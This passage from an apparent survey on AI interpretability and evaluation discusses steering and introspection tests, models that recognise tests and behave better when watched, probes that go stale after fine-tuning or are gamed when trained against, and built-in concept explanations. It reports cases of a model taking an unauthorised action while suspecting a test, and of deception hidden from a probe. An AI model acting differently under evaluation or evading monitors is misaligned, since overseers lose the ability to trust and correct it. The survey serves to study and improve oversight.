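Giving a random control vector the same length as the steering vector isn't enough, because two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by very different amounts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* calls for matching the amount of disruption instead, but achieved this for only one of its eight models. Researchers also need to choose the layer and steering strength using different concepts from the ones they test, since the best of many settings will look good partly by chance.

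*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses a similar design for models that process images. The model names the main object in a picture and, separately, any injected concept. Researchers can then check whether the model reports an injected concept, such as "airplane", as a thought or as something in the picture.

Passing all these tests would show that a model's reports depend on the injection in a specific way. Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the model's own state before calling this introspection in the strong sense, because a simple rule could pass the same tests. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length.

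Evidence about the mechanism is still early. Zou and colleagues found one group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports an injection and another that helps select the position. Restoring the first group to its clean activations suppressed reports even when the second group still carried information about the position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found an internal "gate" that produces "no" by default unless earlier features suppress it. Neither result shows that the model represents its activations as altered, because an anomaly detector could have the same two stages.

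### Safety tests that use steering

The dispute about introspection matters less for safety tests, because steering can distort a test even if the model can't tell steering from a strange prompt, as long as unusual activations change its behavior.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that training models to detect steering made them easier to steer. They steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, and the success rate rose in all five after training, from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma and from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen 2.5 32B. On harmful requests, steering towards compliance also worked better on the trained version of Qwen.

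Part of this increase comes from how the untrained models failed. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen model's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead. Detection training had also weakened Qwen's refusals, raising compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without steering. The experiment shows that a model can report steering and still follow it. Because the training rewarded only reporting, the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it were also rewarded for resisting.

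A model may detect steering, so for now developers can repeat a test with random vectors that have a similar effect on the output, and use several kinds of steering vector. Asking the model whether it noticed the steering is a poor check, because its activations can contain a signal of the steering even when it answers "no".

### Recognising a test

Models can also recognise a test from its wording or setting, as in the Hawthorne-effect experiments mentioned earlier. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

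Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its activations also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching closely.

Counting such mentions misses anything the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results from a natural language autoencoder, a separate model that turns an activation into a written description. In one simulated conversation, a user had become heavily dependent on the model over many months. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". The model behaved well in that conversation. In other cases, it took an unauthorised action even though the descriptions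 suggested it thought it was being tested.

These examples don't show how common the problem is, because most came from an early version of the model and from conversations already flagged as concerning. The descriptions also may not accurately reflect the model's computation.

Researchers test whether recognition changes behaviour by steering it up or down and comparing how the model behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measures this separately from reading recognition in the activations and counting mentions of it. In the Olmo models, recognition was already present before chat training and levelled off after the first stage of fine-tuning, but the effect of steering on behaviour kept growing with each stage.

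The steering itself could cause the change in behaviour, for instance by producing activations that no natural input would. Suppose a vector that suppresses test recognition raises harmful answers from 2% to 6%. If random vectors with a similar overall effect on the model raise them to 5%, only 1 percentage point of the increase is specific to the recognition vector. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) included matched random vectors when it steered Llama-3.1-8B between "test" and "deployment". The recognition vector changed behaviour on three tasks, and the random vectors reproduced none of these changes.

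The effect of steering a model against recognising tests is easier to check when its behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code mainly during evaluations. Steering against test recognition, using a vector taken from the model before this training, made it write code as it would in deployment. The method is harder to check on a commercial model. Hua reports that when Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned answers sometimes became more common. The increase could reflect how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it could be a side effect of the steering.

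## What further training does to an explanation

An explanation of a neural network describes one set of weights, but developers usually soon change those weights. They fine-tune the model on new examples, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or retrain it to correct a fault. The new version may behave much like the old one, even though a tool that explained the old one no longer works.

### Probes, dictionaries and circuits after fine-tuning

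Suppose harmful requests put a model's activations at $(1,0)$ and harmless ones at $(-1,0)$. A probe that reads the first number separates the two kinds of request perfectly. If fine-tuning rotates the activations by 90 degrees, they become $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the probe gives both a score of zero. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a new probe that reads the second number would work as well as the old one did before fine-tuning.

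Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe prompts from ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then applied up to twelve kinds of update to the models and left the probes unchanged. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Others used LoRA, an efficient kind of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the existing weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

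Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one (0.5 is guessing).

| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all updates, the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the probes for unsafe prompts. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled personal information.

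The information had mostly moved, as in the rotation example. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan could also keep the old probes by running both versions of a model on the same unlabelled prompts and fitting a matrix $A$ that maps new activations back to old ones. The old probe then takes $Ah'$ as input, where $h'$ is the new activation. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired them all. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or reach an AUC above 0.70, but the probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

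Developers can repair a stale probe only if they know it is stale, though, and its scores still look normal. They also can't assume that a particular type of probe won't go stale. Duan's most stable probes used the XSTest dataset, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that XSTest probes clearly went stale after fine-tuning on refusals. That study also tried probes that describe an activation by its similarity to reference examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, one version lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average, while another made staleness worse.

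Fine-tuning seems to change the feature activations of a sparse dictionary more than it changes the raw activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and analyzed them with sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. After training on logical inference, the raw activations in layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, while the feature activations of the largest dictionary had a similarity of only 0.557.

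Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by a vector $\sqrt{2-2\times0.96}\approx0.28$ times as long as either one. The dictionary's thresholds can then magnify small changes. If a feature switches on above 1.00, a fall in its input from 1.02 to 0.98 takes its activation from 1.02 to zero. Chopra interprets the divergence as fine-tuning rewriting particular features, but some of it may arise because the dictionary was not trained on the new activations.

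Researchers use the same dictionary across versions of a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to chats with post-trained versions. A shared dictionary makes the versions easy to compare, but researchers should check that it reconstructs each version's activations equally well.

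There is less direct evidence on circuits, and the best of it comes from checkpoints saved during a model's original training. Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, found that high-level mechanisms were consistent across checkpoints and model sizes but the neurons taking part changed considerably. So an explanation such as "some heads copy the right name" may still hold after further training even if "head 9 in layer 9 copies it" does not.

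### Whether a finished model makes sense without its history

Biderman and colleagues go further, arguing that a science of AI has to explain why a model developed a behaviour, and that studying only the finished network can't do this. Studying only the finished network can also mislead. For example, studying neurons that respond to a single class of input once seemed a promising way to understand image networks. Researchers then found that these neurons harmed performance, and later work explained them as leftovers from early training. Someone who examined only the final weights could easily have mistaken them for an important part of the mechanism.

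Training can also provide better tests of an explanation. If a structure appears just before an ability does, researchers can change when the structure forms and see whether the ability's timing changes too. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment that did this with syntax and confirmed that a model's internal syntactic structure caused a jump in its grammatical ability. Comparing a trained network with its random starting point is a simpler check. Sparse autoencoders and some input attributions give plausible results on untrained networks too, so a plausible result alone can't show what a network has learned.

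Training history also affects how well interpretability tools work. Researchers often test these tools on "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a known quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same quirk equally often but had acquired it in different ways. Models that learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs were on average 2.5 times less interpretable to one kind of tool than models trained on it directly. Quirks learned from synthetic data were also harder to find. A tool that finds a planted quirk may therefore miss the same quirk in a model that acquired it another way.

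One reply is that a network's weights determine its output probabilities for any input, regardless of how it got those weights. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", and this didn't require knowing when those features had formed. Duan's repaired probes and the consistent high-level mechanisms also suggest that much of the structure carries over between versions.

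I think the reply is right about explaining a particular output.

A model's training history matters more when researchers want to know which parts of an explanation will hold for the next model, or when two explanations fit the same model equally well. In the second case, Barez and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints. Structure isn't guaranteed to be stable, since Biderman and colleagues also cite cases in which even the high-level mechanism differed between training runs and led to different behaviour on unusual inputs.

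### Readings that become targets

Developers may also use an explanation to choose between models or to correct one. Suppose a probe's reading is

$$r=d+e,$$

where $d$ is how deceptive a model really is and $e$ is everything else that affects the reading. Across 100 candidate models, let $d$ and $e$ vary independently and by equal amounts, with a standard deviation of 1. The model with the lowest reading will on average be about 3.5 below the mean, but half of that comes from $e$. Choosing this model still helps, because its $d$ is about 1.8 below average, but the reading makes it look twice as good as it is.

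Training on the reading can be much worse, because it can create values of $e$ that no candidate had. Suppose training adds a penalty of $0.1r$ to the model's ordinary loss. Lowering $d$ by 1 reduces the penalty by 0.1 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.5, because the model gets worse at its task. Lowering $e$ by 1 reduces the penalty by the same amount and raises the ordinary loss by only 0.01. Training will then lower $e$ and leave $d$ alone. The reading improves while the model stays as deceptive as before, so the probe is no longer informative. Some models can detect steering, but here the model doesn't have to detect the probe, because the gradient lowers $e$ either way. Experiments have shown that training on a reading can stop it from tracking the property it was meant to measure.

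Developers can keep some readings out of training and use them only as checks. But if they throw away every model that fails a check and try again, they are also selecting models on that reading.

### Accurate estimates and poor decisions

An estimate can be a poor guide even if nobody has optimised against it. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, September 2026) tests internal estimates by the decisions they lead to. One task uses name-completion prompts in GPT-2 small. The estimator has to choose a set of attention heads whose removal lowers the logit difference by a target amount $t$, and the same set applies to every prompt.

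Let $t=1$. Removing one set of heads lowers the difference by 1 on every prompt, while removing another lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1, but the first always hits the target and the second always misses by 1. If $Y_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$, the average miss is

$$\mathbb{E}_i|Y_i-t|=\big|\mathbb{E}_i[Y_i]-t\big|+J_t,$$

where $J_t$ is the extra loss from variation between prompts. An estimate of the average says nothing about $J_t$.

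Adding interactions between groups of heads cut the error in predicted average effects from 0.486 to 0.395, but the loss from the chosen actions fell only from 1.016 to 1.015. Even someone who knew every average exactly would have picked the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

In a follow-up with a target of 1, Erramilli trained an estimator to predict the loss directly. Its choices had a loss of 0.891. The choices of the estimator of average effects had a loss of 1.093, which was worse than removing nothing (1.000). Erramilli had picked this target because the direct method did better in a pilot. With a target of 0.5, removing nothing had a lower loss than either estimator's choices.

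Repeated steering can fail in a related way. A controller might steer a model until a reading rises by 2. If each unit of steering raises the reading by 1 but the real property by only 0.5, the controller stops with the property halfway to its target. The error doesn't show in the reading, which has converged on its own target. Erramilli derived a formula for such errors and tested it on small trained transformers, where its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final error.

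In a safety task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handled requests that might exceed a user's permissions, and a monitor could block the riskiest 10% and send the next 10% for review. A probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but it scored an unauthorised deletion like an unauthorised read. Its average loss was 3.334. A score based only on the requested action, ignoring permissions, had a slightly lower loss, 3.176. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the action lowered the AUC to 0.954 and the loss to 2.155. Multiplying the model's own output scores by severity gave an even lower loss, 1.744, so the probe wasn't needed.

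The best monitor also changed from one model to the next. Erramilli compared probes for finding backdoors in submitted code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe read activations from a prompt that didn't ask for a verdict. On Qwen3.5-9B, that probe missed 6.6 backdoors on average, while one that read activations after a request for a verdict missed 2.0. None of these tasks included an attacker who adapts to the monitor, so they don't measure the optimisation problem above.

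### A language model with named concepts

If explanations made afterwards are so fragile, developers could instead train a model to produce its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in masked tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order.

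The explanations depend on a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output. A separate labelling system first tagged the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. The module learns to predict these tags, and learns about three times as many unnamed concepts for whatever the names don't cover. It then splits the final vector into three parts, so the logit for a token $y$ is

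$$\text{logit}(y)=w_y\cdot n+w_y\cdot u+w_y\cdot r .$$

Here $n$ is the sum of the active named concepts, $u$ is the sum of the unnamed ones, $r$ is what remains, and $w_y$ is the output vector for $y$. If a "Texas" concept has an activation of 0.8 and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the logit for "Austin", the concept contributes 1.2. Deleting it inside the module lowers the logit by exactly 1.2, because only a matrix multiplication comes afterwards and nothing can compensate for the deletion.

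The model also links its outputs to parts of the prompt and to sources. For the prompt, it uses Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This is a better baseline than a vector of zeros because the model was trained on masked tokens. But the method also averages over points between the mask and the real token, and the model was never trained on half-masked tokens.

To find sources for an output, the system searches about 11 billion chunks of training text for those most similar to it. Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity and doesn't show that a chunk caused the output. They also say that the similarities reflect the model's own representation if prediction and search use the same encoder. In the actual system, a different model encodes the training text, and a small network translates Steerling's vectors to match. The search itself is accurate, returning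 the right chunk among its top ten results for 96.8% of test queries.

### What readability costs and whether the explanations work

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged 45.4%. The models also differ in data and design, so these comparisons can't show how much of either gap is due to readability.

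A cleaner test compares models with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues trained both kinds across a thousandfold range of computation and found small changes in how performance scaled, with no sign that any performance loss grew with scale. However, the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling-8B, which distorts the results for the smallest models. The estimated performance loss at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation from these smaller pairs.

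After instruction tuning, 89% of the total size of the logit contributions came from concepts and 11% from the remainder. The 89% includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read. A language model rated how well each named concept's name matched the tokens it promotes, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. In a blind study, people rated the system's concept names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50). That study tested whether the names suited a set of words, not whether the model used the concepts as named.

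Steering was a harder test, and the first version of the model did badly. About a third of the concepts tested never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers injected them into earlier layers. Steering expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. The researchers concluded that the model had not been trained on such injections, a problem post-hoc interventions share. After they trained it to respond to injections, its scores for both concept expression and text quality improved.

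A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that secretly carries information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be exactly right, but a reader would misunderstand what had contributed. Further training can make this sort of problem worse. A measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. (The paper's text calls this a decrease, but its table shows a rise, and lower is better.)

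### The case against explaining models afterwards

Madsen and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training makes the explanations from any post-hoc method valid. Training doesn't require a model to use the information that a probe finds, to respond sensibly to a missing word, or to compute with the features in a sparse dictionary. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different features, and that random versions matched fully trained ones on some tests. Their argument is broader than Rudin's complaint about imitation models because it also covers tools that examine the original model's internals.

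They add a problem that would remain even if every explanation were faithful. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data. The models

$$f(x)=2x_1-x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=2x_2-x_1$$

then make identical predictions. At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the correct contributions are $(2,-1)$ for $f$ and $(-1,2)$ for $g$. An applicant who asks whether $x_1$ helped would get opposite answers depending on which model the developer happened to train. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

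The existence of $g$ doesn't matter to someone auditing $f$, who wants to know what $f$ does. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants advice that will still hold after the developer retrains the model, or who treats the explanation as a fact about the world.

One model may also have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many computational descriptions that fitted the same small network trained on logic gates. The paper considered whether this was because training had stopped before the networks were perfect, and concluded that better training alone probably wouldn't solve the problem.

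Madsen and colleagues respond to the Rashomon effect by fixing, before training, the list of named concepts, the baseline and the way contributions add up. Two training runs would then give explanations in the same vocabulary. The explanations could still differ, because each run would learn different weights for producing the concept activations. In the example above, both models already have the same two named inputs.

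### Codes in place of concepts

Other designs make the internal steps readable without choosing the concepts in advance. With codebook features, which Gao and colleagues describe in their survey, the model has to express each hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. If a hidden state of $(2.9,1.1)$ becomes the sum of two codes, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the next layer receives $(3,1)$. A post-hoc dictionary would leave an error of $(-0.1,0.1)$ to explain, but here later layers can't use anything the codes leave out.

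This gives codebook features an advantage over Steerling-8B, whose concepts appear only at the end of an otherwise ordinary transformer. On the Dallas prompt, Steerling could show that a "Texas" concept supported "Austin", but not how the earlier layers computed "Texas". But codes have no names, so researchers still have to work out what each one means after training. Gao and colleagues report that codebook features have been tested only on fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

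### Which assumptions built-in explanations still need

In Steerling-8B, only the contributions from concepts to logits add up by design. The layers that produce the concepts are still nonlinear. A concept may activate only when "Dallas" and "capital" appear together, and scores for the two words would then be as ambiguous as they were for AND and OR. The codes have the same limit, because the layers between them can combine codes in any way.

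Both designs still require the assumption that a snapshot is representative. Steerling adds up a concept's contributions over a whole chunk of text, while most tools explain only a single token. But in its benchmark runs, it fills in one token per forward pass, and each token affects those filled in later, so the sum doesn't show how an early choice led to a later one. Madsen and colleagues suggest following an agent's concepts from step to step, but leave this to future work.

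Reading the concepts doesn't change the model. Unlike a frozen probe, the sum stays exact after every update because the model recomputes it from its current weights. The concepts' meanings can still drift, as the rising overlap suggests. Madsen and colleagues also propose rewarding future models for using particular concepts in their decisions. The readings would then become training targets, and a model could satisfy the reward by moving the same information into its unnamed concepts.
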